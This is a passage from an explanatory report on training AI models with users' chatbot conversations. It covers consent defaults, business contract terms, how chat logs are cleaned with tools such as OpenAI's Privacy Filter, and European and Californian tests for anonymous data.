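The smaller group under opt-in still produces a lot of data. If each person has 20 chats a month, 10 million users produce 200 million chats. A fault that appears once in a million chats would turn up about 200 times a month, which is enough to study. With 90 million users under opt-out, it would turn up 1,800 times. The difference starts to matter for a fault that appears once in 100 million chats, which would turn up twice a month under opt-in and 18 times under opt-out.

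A more serious problem is that people who opt in may differ from those who don't. In noyb's survey, 10% of men but only 4% of women wanted Meta to train on their data. If the chatbot has 50 million male and 50 million female users who opt in at these rates, 5 million men and 2 million women will opt in, making the group 71% male.

If more men than women opt in, the imbalance can change what a model learns. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women prefer short answers, so that users as a whole are evenly divided. In the opt-in group, 54% prefer short answers, and a reward model trained on their ratings will lean slightly towards brevity. The developer can restore the balance between men and women by counting each woman's rating two and a half times.

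Weighting works only for differences the developer can measure. People with an illness, a debt or a violent partner may be the least willing to share their chats, and the company may not know who they are. The training data would then include plenty of conversations about recipes and code, but fewer of those in which a poor answer does the most harm. Giving extra weight to chats from the few sick people who opted in doesn't fully solve this, since their questions may differ from those of sick people who didn't.

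The best statistical argument for training by default is that few people opt out, which limits the distortion. Even if all 10 million who opted out were women, women would still make up 44% of the remaining 90 million.

### Opt-out or opt-in

Companies that train by default make three main claims for it. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) argued that real conversations are broader and more varied than the company's other data, and that its models could learn colloquial phrases and local references from them. Anthropic says that training on users' chats will make its misuse filters more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, which benefits everyone, including people who refuse. Refusing can also be easy. When GitHub announced its new default on 25 March 2026, it gave users 30 days before training began and kept the choice of anyone who had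 already refused data collection for product improvement. If everyone benefits and opting out takes a minute, asking first loses useful data to protect many people who would not have minded.

The argument from breadth is sound, but it supports recruiting more widely at least as well as including everyone. A company whose data lacks Irish idioms can invite Irish users to contribute, and pay them. The argument from safety filters justifies using only a sample of ordinary chats, and it gives even less support for training the chatbot itself on them. Refusing takes only a minute in the settings, but users can do it only if they know the setting exists.

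That is also the main argument for opt-in. If the British figures applied to the 100 million users, about 54 million would not know that their chats could be used for training. If everyone who turned training off did know, those 54 million would make up 60% of the 90 million who stayed in. The company could truthfully report that 90% of its users had not objected, even though most of those users would not have known that their chats could be used this way.

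A good argument for opt-out is that people may refuse a request to contribute even when they would like the result. Each user gets the better model whether or not she contributes, so she has no selfish reason to say yes. If everyone reasons this way, the model gets worse for all of them. OpenAI appeals to this idea with the phrase "for everyone." However, blood banks and charities have the same difficulty and still ask, and a company that also profits from the contribution has less excuse for not asking.

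Tran and colleagues provide some evidence for a middle position. They showed each participant 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received ChatGPT conversations, and asked how appropriate this was from 0 to 100. Scenarios in which people were not told scored 4.2 points lower than those in which they were asked for consent beforehand. Scenarios in which people were told but not asked scored only 0.4 points lower than those with consent, a difference that could easily be chance. On this evidence, people care more about being told than about being asked, and a clear notice with an easy opt-out would satisfy them nearly as well as opt-in.

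But even when people had consented and the organisation received anonymised chats with personal details removed, the average score was about 41, below the neutral point of 50. Scores did not differ detectably by recipient or purpose, even between training future models and studying the risks of AI. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when asked in a real product.

Behaviour does differ from stated attitudes. In the same survey, 82% of participants considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT. That does not show that they agreed to training, since people can have other reasons for sharing such information, as Ruth did when she asked about ibuprofen because she needed an answer that evening.

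King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in. This is the better rule for private chats, because a smaller group of willing users can provide the conversations developers need for most purposes. Asking every user to choose, with no preset answer, would probably produce a larger and more varied group than a switch hidden in the settings, since it reaches people who would agree but would never look for the switch. A provider that can show why it still needs more data could then pay for it.

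### When one person's agreement is not enough

Some legal scholars think even a perfect consent screen would fail to protect users' privacy. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Daniel Solove argued that people can't protect their privacy one decision at a time, because they deal with too many companies and because harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed harmless when shared. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he called most privacy consent a fiction and proposed that it give companies only a weak, restricted licence.

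Model training is a good example of what worries Solove. Ruth could agree today to let a company train a model to explain blood tests, but the company might reuse the training set for a later model with abilities nobody has yet described to her. She also has no way to estimate the risk. King and colleagues point out that isolating the effect of one piece of training data is practically impossible, though research suggests that the risk of including it is not zero. In an honest notice, the company would have to admit that it doesn't know all the consequences either.

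Salomé Viljoen objects in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that data about one person is valuable largely because it reveals something about others. A model could learn from consenting users which medicines people with kidney disease tend to ask about, and then guess that a stranger who mentions those medicines has the disease. The stranger may have refused to let his conversations be used for training, or never used a chatbot before, but this doesn't prevent the inference because the model doesn't need his data to make it. Viljoen concludes that decisions about data should be made democratically, and others have proposed collective bargaining.

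Still, a refusal protects people from some harms. A model can't memorise a hospital letter it never trained on, however much it has learned about kidney disease from other people. Individual choice is a reasonable way to control the use of a particular document, though it works poorly for controlling what a model can infer about a whole group.

Ruth's father has neither kind of protection. The letter is about him, but the provider asks only Ruth, so opt-in improves her position but not his. The same is true of the colleague in a complaint about work, the friend in a question about an affair, and the patient in a nurse's question. None of them sees the pop-up, so they can object only if they find out about the chat, and the person who wrote it may be the least likely to tell them.

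For this reason, a provider needs some limits that apply even when the user has agreed. Besides leaving out uploaded documents, it can remove passages about identifiable people other than the user. It can also treat agreement as covering only the use it described, and ask again before any new use, which is close to Solove's weak licence. Solove's and Viljoen's objections are not a reason to stop asking users, because a company that didn't ask would still have the letter about Ruth's father, but without anyone's agreement.

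### Children and teenagers

King and colleagues object to training on children's chats because children cannot legally consent to it. In law, that depends on the child's age and country. Under the GDPR, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's authorisation for users under 16, although countries may lower the age to 13. Ireland has kept it at 16. A chatbot provider that relies on legitimate interests instead of consent doesn't have to meet this rule. In the United States, the federal rule on parental consent covers only children under 13, so a 14-year-old may get the same default as an adult unless the company decides otherwise.

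King and colleagues found that Google trains on teenagers' conversations only if they opt in. Adults are included by default. This policy is better than treating teenagers as adults, but a 13-year-old who turns on the setting to be helpful is unlikely to know what training involves.

OpenAI lets parents manage the training setting on linked accounts. A parent may understand the choice better than the child does, but teenagers sometimes ask chatbots about things they are hiding from their parents. A parent who agrees to training on those conversations does so without knowing what is in them.

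Children also have longer to regret the decision, since a model may still carry traces of a 14-year-old's conversations after she has grown up. King and colleagues warn that keeping young people's chats and training on them could conflict with a California law that gives minors the right to have some of their online material erased. They recommend that companies never include children by default. A rule excluding all children would be easier to apply, because nobody would have to judge whether a particular child had understood the decision.

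Excluding children's accounts from training does not exclude all data about children, because parents ask chatbots about their children's rashes, school reports and tantrums, often giving the child's name and sometimes a photograph. The account belongs to an adult who can agree to training, so a filter based on the user's age would let the conversation through. A provider that wants to keep children's data out of its models has to check who a chat is about as well as who wrote it.

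## Terms for businesses, developers and workplaces

When a company pays for its staff to use a chatbot, the contract usually bars the provider from training on what they type. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, a help article for developers, describes this as the default for ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. But some business customers share their data in return for a discount, and some lose the protection when a software vendor changes its terms.

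### Why providers leave business data alone

Under European law, a provider that trained its own models on a business customer's data would become a controller as well as a processor. It would then need its own legal ground for using data about the customer's staff and clients, even though it has never dealt with them.

Trade secrets give businesses another reason to keep their data out of training. The law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it. If a manufacturer lets a chatbot provider train on its designs, the model might repeat them to a competitor, and a court might later decide that the manufacturer didn't take reasonable steps. Its contracts with clients may also forbid it to share the designs.

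Large customers can also insist on better terms, because a bank buying 50,000 accounts can take its business to a competitor. An individual user like Ruth has to accept her chatbot's terms or do without it.

The result is the two-tiered system that King and colleagues describe, and there is a reasonable case for it. Much of what business users type belongs to other people, such as clients or patients, and the users have no authority to give it away. Business customers also pay, while many consumers get the service free.

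However, a chat's sensitivity depends on its contents, so Ruth's father's letter is just as private on her personal account as on the hospital's. Payment doesn't explain the difference either, since people who pay for ChatGPT Pro still get the consumer default. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI is giving selected researchers a year of access roughly equivalent to that $200-a-month plan, with business-grade privacy and no training on their chats. OpenAI can evidently provide much the same product without training on users' chats, even when they pay nothing. The processor role explains why business contracts are stricter, but it does little to justify the consumer default, because the provider chose to be the controller of consumers' chats.

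### Free tokens and small discounts

OpenAI invites API customers to give up this protection. An organisation's owner can share feedback, test and fine-tuning data, or all its prompts and answers. Some organisations that choose the last option get free tokens every day. According to OpenAI's *Good News! Extended*, the offer was due to end on 30 April 2025, but the company extended it and promised 30 days' notice before stopping it.

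The allowance depends on the customer's usage tier, which rises with spending. Customers in the upper tiers get up to 1 million tokens a day on large models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, plus 10 million on smaller ones. Those in the lowest two tiers get a quarter of that.

Suppose a company in an upper tier sends Sol 1 million tokens a day, made up of 800,000 in prompts and 200,000 in answers. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from August 2026, charges $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. The free tokens are therefore worth:

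0.8 × $4 + 0.2 × $20 = $7.20 a day

OpenAI is in effect paying $7.20 per million tokens, or $2,628 over a year at a million tokens a day. It guaranteed the promotional price behind these figures only until 21 November 2026. At the earlier prices of $5 and $30, listed in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, the same traffic would be worth $10 a day.

The implied price falls quickly with volume, because the customer shares everything it sends from its enabled projects, including the tokens it pays for. Using the same token mix and list prices, the table compares this price with a 1% discount from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

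| Tokens shared per day | Normal bill | Value of OpenAI's free tokens | OpenAI's price per million | OpenRouter's price per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $7.20 | $7.20 | $7.20 | $0.07 |
| 10 million | $72 | $7.20 | $0.72 | $0.07 |
| 100 million | $720 | $7.20 | $0.07 | $0.07 |

These prices are a poor measure of what the conversations are worth for training, because the discount depends on the price of the model. With the same mix of tokens, the free allowance is worth $4 per million tokens on GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.40 on GPT-5.6 Luna, even if the customer asks identical questions. The allowance also costs OpenAI less than it saves the customer, since OpenAI pays only to run the computers.

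If a request would take a customer's total for the day past the allowance, OpenAI bills the whole request. In its example, a customer who has used 975,000 tokens and sends a request for 30,000 pays for all 30,000.

OpenAI asks customers who turn on data sharing not to include anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary. A law firm or hospital that followed this instruction could share almost nothing from its daily work. The sensible way to share data is to put harmless traffic, such as tests on invented documents, in a separate project and turn on sharing only there.

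OpenRouter pays most customers less for their data and takes broader rights to it. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), a customer who opts into prompt logging grants a perpetual, irrevocable licence for OpenRouter's "own commercial and business purposes". The company may "license or sell" the content in anonymised form. OpenRouter states that it has never sold or licensed prompt data, and logging is off by default. But a customer who later turns logging off cannot revoke the licence for prompts already logged, so OpenRouter could still sell them in anonymised form.

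An engineer who has read only OpenRouter's terms or only its privacy page could easily turn on the wrong setting, because the two documents use similar names for different things. Under the terms, turning on "prompt logging" grants the broad licence. On the privacy page, "Private Input & Output Logging" only saves prompts for the customer to view, and a separate setting lets OpenRouter use them.

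OpenRouter's customers also have to consider the companies whose models they reach through it. If a customer opts out of training, OpenRouter stops sending their requests to providers that train on them. It has separate settings for paid and free models. Opting out doesn't change what OpenRouter itself does with the prompts.

Google connects free use and training more directly. Developers who pay for the Gemini API can log their requests and choose to share the logs for model training. Under Google's *Data logging and sharing*, the terms for "Unpaid Services" apply to shared logs, even though the developer is a paying customer.

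### Personal and business plans for code

GitHub's training default of April 2026 covers the individual Copilot plans but excludes the Business and Enterprise plans and repositories (code stores) that an enterprise owns. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* adds that student and teacher accounts are exempt.

GitHub also promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage. But when an individual user works on a private repository with Copilot, the code Copilot reads may become training data unless the user has opted out. This matters most to freelancers, because a programmer on a Pro plan who opens a client's code may share it for training without the client knowing.

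The software company Tenki reports that GitHub's FAQ also lists an exclusion for members of paid organisations and their outside collaborators. The freelancer's client would then be protected if it had added her to a paid organisation. If it had only emailed her the files, it would have to rely on her settings.

An employer can prevent AI training on its code by restricting which accounts staff use. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use Copilot on institutional code only through the university's licences, unless they have turned off training on a personal plan and received written approval in advance. Such a rule works only if the employer also provides a licence, since people with a deadline will otherwise use whatever account they have.

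### When software vendors widen their rights

A business may also find that a vendor it has used for years wants to train on its data. In March 2023, Zoom changed its terms in a way that appeared to give it sweeping control over customer data for AI training. Few people noticed until a website reported the change five months later. According to Engadget's *Zoom reverses policy that allowed it to train AI on customer data*, Zoom first published a blog post promising not to do what its terms allowed. After more complaints, it changed the terms as well, and now says that it does not train AI models on video, audio or chats "without customer consent". If "customer" means the company that pays for the account, this does not require consent from the other people on the call.

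In May 2024, users of the workplace messaging service Slack noticed that its privacy principles allowed it to train on their messages unless their organisation emailed to opt out. Slack replied that it used the data for features such as channel and emoji recommendations, not to train large language models, and reworded the principles. Adobe had a similar dispute that year, when it changed its terms and customers feared that it would feed their work to AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* calls the change routine, but Adobe had to explain it in several blog posts.

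Businesses use HubSpot's software to keep records of their customers and sales. On 1 July 2026, HubSpot published terms for Contact Discovery, a planned feature that would help sales teams find new people to approach. PPC Land's *HubSpot kills Contact Discovery terms after customer backlash* (2026) reports that HubSpot planned to build a shared dataset partly from its customers' accounts, using names, job titles, employers, work emails and signs of whether an email address was live. The dataset would leave out notes, deals and call recordings. Customers who took part would get more accurate contact data in return.

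Under new data-sharing terms, HubSpot automatically enrolled customers who used its existing data-enrichment tools. CXM's *HubSpot's Controversial New Customer Data Sharing Deal Didn't Survive the Week* (2026) reports that opting out involved three separate settings. A customer asked on HubSpot's forum whether turning off AI training would also keep contacts out of the shared pool, and whether opting out would affect data already contributed. Some customers threatened to leave, according to The Next Web's *HubSpot tried to feed its AI with customer data*. HubSpot withdrew the terms on 5 July without answering the forum questions. Its product chief, Duncan Lennox, wrote "We made a mistake" and promised that any future version would be opt-in.

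That headline confuses HubSpot's plan to share contacts between customers with its older right to train AI on customer data. HubSpot's *Customer Terms of Service* (2026), last modified in April, lets the company train its models on customer data unless the customer opts out. Customers forced HubSpot to drop the sharing plan within days, but the training default and its opt-out were still in the terms in August, according to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. Meanwhile, HubSpot's *Our ecosystem vision for the agent era* announced a new restriction on model training for outside developers and assured customers that their data belongs to them.

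Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking tool Jira and the document tool Confluence, gave customers far more time. It began rolling out new settings in April 2026 and set 17 August as the date it would start using customer data to improve its products for everyone. Carey (2026), in *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier*, puts the number of customers at about 300,000.

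Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* divides customer data into two kinds. "In-app data" is what people write, such as the text of a page or a comment on a task. Atlassian uses it by default on the Free and Standard plans but not on Premium or Enterprise, and administrators on any plan can change the setting. Atlassian uses "metadata" by default on every plan, and only Enterprise customers can turn this off.

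What Atlassian calls metadata includes simple measures, such as how complex a page is, but also common phrases and topics taken from prompts and answers in its chatbot, Rovo. Its examples are harmless, such as "vacation policy", and it promises to remove names and drop phrases that may be unique to one customer. But customers on the three cheaper plans cannot keep their staff's chats out of this process.

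That is hard to reconcile with the role of a processor, which is supposed to act on the customer's instructions. European privacy law stops applying to a phrase once it is truly anonymous, but it still applies while Atlassian extracts the phrase from a chat that contains personal data. Atlassian would have to argue that the customer gave that instruction by accepting the contract, or find its own legal ground for the extraction.

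Customers whose data is excluded have the strongest position. According to its *Data contribution FAQs*, Atlassian takes no data from government bodies, customers with American health-privacy compliance, or certain financial firms, but it does take data from schools and universities, including those a government runs. Business software companies, too, are starting to reserve privacy for their most expensive plans. Atlassian customers who move down from Enterprise lose their right to refuse metadata collection after 30 days' notice.

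### Who can agree for staff, clients and callers

In each of these products, a few people decide for everyone else. Only an organisation's owner can turn on OpenAI's data sharing, an administrator sets Atlassian's controls, and OpenRouter's terms let an administrator turn on model training for all the organisation's users. Someone with less authority can sometimes commit the company too. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* can take effect when the customer first accepts them electronically, which may happen when an engineer clicks a button to get an API key.

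The providers make the customer responsible for ensuring that everyone else has agreed. A customer that shares data with OpenAI confirms that it has "the appropriate permissions", and OpenRouter's customers guarantee that they have all the necessary rights and consents. Like Ruth's guarantee about the hospital letter, these promises do not replace permission from the other people involved.

An employer usually owns the code and documents its staff produce, so it can license them. If they contain personal data, the employer would normally also need a legal ground other than consent, because European authorities doubt that employees can freely consent when refusing may harm their position at work. It would also have to tell staff what it was sharing and why. GitHub already trains on data from Microsoft's employees and plans to add data from its own, but its announcement does not mention whether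 employees can refuse.

Employees can also share other people's material. Once an owner enables feedback in OpenAI's testing tool, any member of the organisation can press thumbs-down, which sends OpenAI the whole conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. The owner's one decision covers all such feedback, and the employee may not consider whose files they are sending.

Clients have usually agreed to less than employees have. If a confidentiality agreement allows it, a consultant can use a processor to analyse a client's accounts, but letting that processor train on them would probably break the agreement. The client would bear most of the risk, although the consultant would get the free tokens. The people in HubSpot's contact records were even further removed from the decision. HubSpot enrolled its customers by default unless they opted out, and even under the opt-in it promised,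 the business that holds a person's details would decide whether to share them for training.

Calls and meetings can include people who have no contract with anyone involved. The lawsuit against Otter, the AI notetaker, concerns such participants. The person who starts the recording can consent for herself, but under California's wiretap law she cannot consent for the others. Telling participants that a call "may be recorded" also does not tell them whether the recording will be used for training.

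Suppose Ruth phones the hospital about her father's results, and the hospital's software transcribes the call. The hospital can instruct the supplier to produce a transcript for the hospital's records. If the supplier also wanted to train on the call, it would need a legal ground and an exception for health data. Ruth could agree to the use of her voice, but most of the call is about her father, who is not on the line to agree. A hospital should therefore keep training off for all such calls, and so should any business that records conversations with outsiders.

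### What a buyer should check

A buyer should first find out which documents are part of the contract. HubSpot links to help articles in its terms but states that they are not part of the contract, so a promise made only in a help article may be hard to enforce. A small firm that cannot negotiate can still use the following points to compare vendors and plans.

The training clause should cover prompts, answers, files, feedback and test data, and should rule out using them to "improve" or "develop" products as well as to "train" models. It should apply by default. The exact wording matters. Under HubSpot's clause, for example, the company "will no longer collect" data for training after an opt-out, which does not clearly stop it from training on data it already has.

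Contracts need a separate clause for de-identified data, because vendors often define it, or "usage data", separately from customer data and keep broader rights over it. The *Data usage policy* of Doubleword, which runs AI models for other businesses, lets the company use "Usage Data" to improve its service. This is harmless if the term covers only response times and token counts. The buyer should make sure that the definition excludes anything staff typed and any phrases taken from it, and that the contract bars the vendor from trying to identify anyone.

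The ban on training should also bind every subcontractor. HubSpot's July update added three names to its list of companies that handle customer data. GitHub rules out sharing Copilot data with "independent service providers", but ITPro reports that the company may hire service providers to help train its models if they use the data only for GitHub. A buyer needs a full list of subcontractors, notice before the vendor adds one, and a right to object. With a service like OpenRouter, the buyer also has to read each model provider's terms, because OpenRouter accepts no liability for errors in them.

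Contracts should state retention periods in days, with separate figures for chats, logs and backups. OpenRouter can change how long it keeps stored content by updating its documentation. Some providers offer zero data retention, which removes most stored copies. OpenAI does not let accounts with this setting join its sharing programme.

The buyer should ask for an email to a named person at least 90 days before any change of terms, and a right to leave with a refund. Atlassian gave its customers about 90 days to review the settings, while HubSpot's new terms applied on the day it published them. The contract should also keep old data under the old terms, and switching subscription plans should never turn training on.

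Finally, the buyer should ask what the vendor will do with data it has already used, and how it will prove that it has done so. Under Doubleword's policy, withdrawing an opt-in affects only future use. Atlassian promises to remove data a customer contributed earlier, and The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reports that the company will also retrain its models after an opt-out. That is an unusually strong promise, and a customer should ask how soon the retraining happens. Other vendors may be unable to delete even ordinary records. OpenRouter, for example, tells customers that it cannot delete activity logs on request. A useful deletion certificate would list the live copies, backups, logs, training sets and subcontractors' copies, with a date for each, and name any model already trained on the data.

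## Preparing and guarding the stored conversations

Even after a company has settled whose chats it may use, it can't train on its raw logs. They include chats from people who refused, chats from children, and documents like the hospital letter about Ruth's father. Engineers have to clean the logs first, and then control who can open the cleaned copies, which may stay in storage for years.

### The order of cleaning

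The first step is to leave out chats from business accounts, users who refused training and accounts that probably belong to children. Engineers can do this only while each chat is still linked to an account, because the company records the user's age and choices there.

Engineers next discard whatever the company has decided not to train on, such as conversations about health or uploaded documents. A topic filter can be less precise than a misuse classifier, because discarding a harmless chat doesn't hurt the user. If the filter wrongly discards a tenth of 10 million chats, the company still has 9 million. Engineers can therefore set it to discard anything that looks even slightly medical.

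Then they cut the link between the chat and the account, and search the remaining text for names, numbers and addresses. *OpenAI says its rogue agents posted 53 ChatGPT users’ images online* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI first removes account details, then uses a filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers.

Cutting the link between chats and accounts protects users from anyone who later opens the training set, but it also means the company can't tell which chats are Ruth's if she changes her mind or something goes wrong with the data. The company can postpone this problem by giving each account a random code and letting only a few people see the list of codes. It could then remove her chats during a waiting period before training and destroy the list afterwards, though the chats remain personal data until it does.

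### How many chats contain personal details

Surveys show that many people tell chatbots private things. In the American survey by Tran and colleagues, over a third of ChatGPT users had discussed their personal finances, and even more had discussed health. These figures are shares of people, based on what they remembered and were willing to report. Someone who asked about a rash once counts the same as someone who asks every day, so they don't measure how many chats need cleaning.

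To estimate how many of its chats contain identifying details, a company has to have people label a random sample. If 50 chats out of 1,000 contain such a detail, the true share is probably between about 4% and 6%. Outsiders could do the same with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. But its users knew they were sharing their chats, so a count there may understate how often people type identifying details when they think nobody is reading.

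### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter works

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal details in text. Anyone can download it and run it on a laptop, so a company can clean its chats without sending them elsewhere. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) describes in unusual detail how the filter works and how it fails.

The filter looks for eight kinds of detail: names of private people, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates such as a date of birth, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It gives every token in the chat a probability for each of 33 labels. One label means "nothing private". The other 32 are divided equally among the eight kinds of detail, with four labels each to mark a token as the beginning, middle, end or whole of a detail.

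Choosing the most probable label for each token separately could produce nonsense, such as a name that ends without having begun. A second step therefore compares whole sequences of labels and picks the best one that makes sense. Other software can then replace each private detail with a placeholder. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the name becomes a placeholder for a private person and the address becomes one for a private address. Engineers can adjust the second step to mask more text, which misses fewer private details but removes more harmless words.

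Developers also have to decide what should replace the names they remove. Placeholders are simple, but a model trained on enough of them may start writing them itself. Invented names keep the text natural, and if the filter misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones around it. Each name's replacement should stay the same within a chat so that the story still makes sense, but change between chats so that nobody can use it to connect them.

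### Where the filter fails

On a large set of artificial examples, Privacy Filter flagged 98.0% of the tokens it should have, and 94.0% of its flags were correct. On artificial medical consultations and legal questions, which are closer to what Ruth typed, it flagged 79.5% of the tokens it should have, and only 41.4% of its flags counted as correct.

Part of this drop comes from the second test, which included unusual kinds of account number. It also treated only the questioner's own details as private, so the filter was marked wrong whenever it masked somebody else's name. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of that test's training examples, it found 96.0% of the details labelled private, and 96.3% of what it flagged was correct. But the improvement came partly from learning the test's rule about whose details count as private, which would leave Ruth's father's name in the chat. A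 company that adapts the filter to its own data has to check that its labels cover third parties.

The filter also depends heavily on nearby words. OpenAI wrote simple English sentences in which a clue such as "my home landline number" came before the detail, after it, or not at all.

| Detail | Found with the clue before | Found with the clue after | Found with no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
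| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight kinds | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

The filter has a good chance of catching a date of birth when a form prints "Date of birth" in front of it, but not when someone answers a chatbot's question with just the date. It missed most addresses even when the sentence introduced them as addresses. This is a serious weakness because an address can identify a household without a name.

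The filter has particular trouble with details that a user explains far in advance. In one test, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. The filter missed the number more often as the text in between grew longer. It also found fewer details when people spelled out digits as words or put extra spaces inside a number, both of which happen in transcribed speech and hurried typing. OpenAI lists uncommon names, initials, regional naming customs and languages other than English as further risks. It recommends keeping human reviewers for medical, legal and financial text, and states that the filter does not guarantee anonymity.

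### What a 98% filter leaves behind

If a company has 10 million chats and 5% of them contain identifying details, a filter that catches 98% of those 500,000 chats still misses 10,000.

That estimate is too optimistic if the 98% comes from a test like OpenAI's, which counts tokens rather than chats. A hospital letter can contain a name, a date of birth, an address, a phone number and a patient number, and a single missed detail may be enough to identify the patient. If the filter finds each detail with probability r, and a chat has k details, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − r^k. With r = 0.98 and k = 5, that is 9.6%, or about 48,000 chats that still contain an identifying detail.

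Engineers can do much better by discarding the whole chat whenever the filter finds anything. A chat then gets through only if the filter misses every detail, which has probability (1 − r)^k. The table applies both methods to the 500,000 chats.

| Details in each chat | Masking, r = 98% | Masking, r = 79.5% | Discarding, r = 79.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 102,500 | 102,500 |
| 5 | about 48,000 | about 341,000 | about 180 |
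| 10 | about 91,000 | about 450,000 | fewer than 1 |

The formulas assume that misses are independent. But a filter that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time, so masking works somewhat better than the table suggests and discarding works worse. Even so, a weak filter that discards chats can protect people better than a strong one that masks words.

The chats with the most personal details are likely to include letters, job applications and emails that users wanted help with, so discarding these chats would give the model less practice at such writing. A developer can fill much of that gap with invented letters.

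Someone also has to check the cleaned chats for personal details that were missed. If 10,000 of the 10 million chats still contain one, or one in 1,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 chats has a 37% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 chats without finding any. Reviewers would be reading private conversations, which is a good reason to keep the team small and carefully supervised.

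### Why a story can identify someone

Even if a filter removes every name and identifying number from a conversation, the remaining details can identify someone. For example, suppose a user in a city of one million people writes that her father is 71, goes to dialysis and used to teach music. About 500,000 of the residents are male. If one in 100 of them is 71, that leaves 5,000 men. If one in 250 of those is on dialysis, 20 remain. If one in 100 of those taught music, the expected number of matches is 0.2, so the father is probably the only person who fits.

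None of the Privacy Filter's eight categories clearly covers an age, an illness or a former job, partly because OpenAI designed the filter to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person. A chat without any context would be of little use for training.

People who know the father could identify him without any arithmetic. A former pupil, for example, could recognise him from the dialysis and the music lessons, and would then learn about his illness.

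Making details vaguer helps hide who a chat is about. If the chat said only that a retired man in his seventies was on dialysis, about 200 men in the city might fit, and the question about his medicine would be just as useful. But software that looks for names can't do this. A model or a person has to identify which facts the question depends on, and both will sometimes make mistakes.

### Europe's test for anonymous data

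The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to say that their cleaned chats are anonymous. On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft test for such claims in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

The EDPB defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their names. In its example, many people on a street wear black suits and many have dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero.

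A dataset is safely anonymous if it meets three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation.** The data contains no unique combination of details that relates to a single person.
- **No Linkage.** As McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises it, nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person.
- **No Inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is about a particular person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and goes beyond general knowledge.

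Almost any long chat fails No Record Isolation, because no two people write the same thing about the same events. The EDPB uses "record" to mean everything in the dataset known to relate to one person, and the risk grows with the size of that record. If a company keeps a year of Ruth's chats together under one code, the record contains far more that could identify her than any single chat.

Linking records to people can be very simple. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* describes the EDPB's example of a board game shop that removes customers' names from its sales records. Customers list the games they own on a public website, so matching the lists could reconnect the purchases to the people. A chat can be linked to Ruth in the same way if she asked the chatbot to polish a message and then posted the result on a patients' forum under her own name.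 Anyone with the chat could find her by searching for a sentence from the message.

The inference criterion covers only inferences about people whose own data is in the dataset. If a company uses patterns in the chats to guess that a stranger has kidney disease, the EDPB doesn't count this against the dataset. A dataset can therefore pass the test and still enable the harm that worries Salomé Viljoen.

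If the data fails a criterion, the company can still try to show that nobody likely to get hold of it could identify anyone in it. That is hard for chats, because the company may have to consider dishonest employees, hackers, journalists, and the user's friends and neighbours. The EDPB also warns companies against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try. It expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, so chats that are anonymous when a company stores them may not be five years later.

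Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everybody in it. If some records still identify people and the company doesn't handle them separately, it has to treat the whole dataset as personal data. The company can't separate the 10,000 chats that slipped through the filter because it doesn't know which they are, so all 10 million would remain subject to the GDPR.

Counts are much easier to make anonymous than chats, but they can also reveal information about individuals. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A company that publishes ratings by customer or by team should leave out very small groups for the same reason.

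The EDPB tells companies not to call data "de-identified" if people in it are still identifiable. OpenAI and Anthropic use the word for copies they keep after a user deletes a chat. If those copies still contain stories like the music teacher's, a European user could reasonably complain that the word misled her.

### California puts more weight on promises

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, information is de-identified if nobody could reasonably use it to infer things about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to one. The company holding it must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and require the same of every recipient by contract. OpenAI makes this promise in its American privacy policy.

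The two standards start from similar questions. A chat that names its author fails both, and the music teacher's story should too, since someone could reasonably link it to him. The standards differ most over contracts, which are one of California's conditions. The EDPB accepts contract terms only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore them. A company that sends lightly cleaned chats to a partner and relies on the partner's promise not to look for names would have a better argument in California than in Europe.

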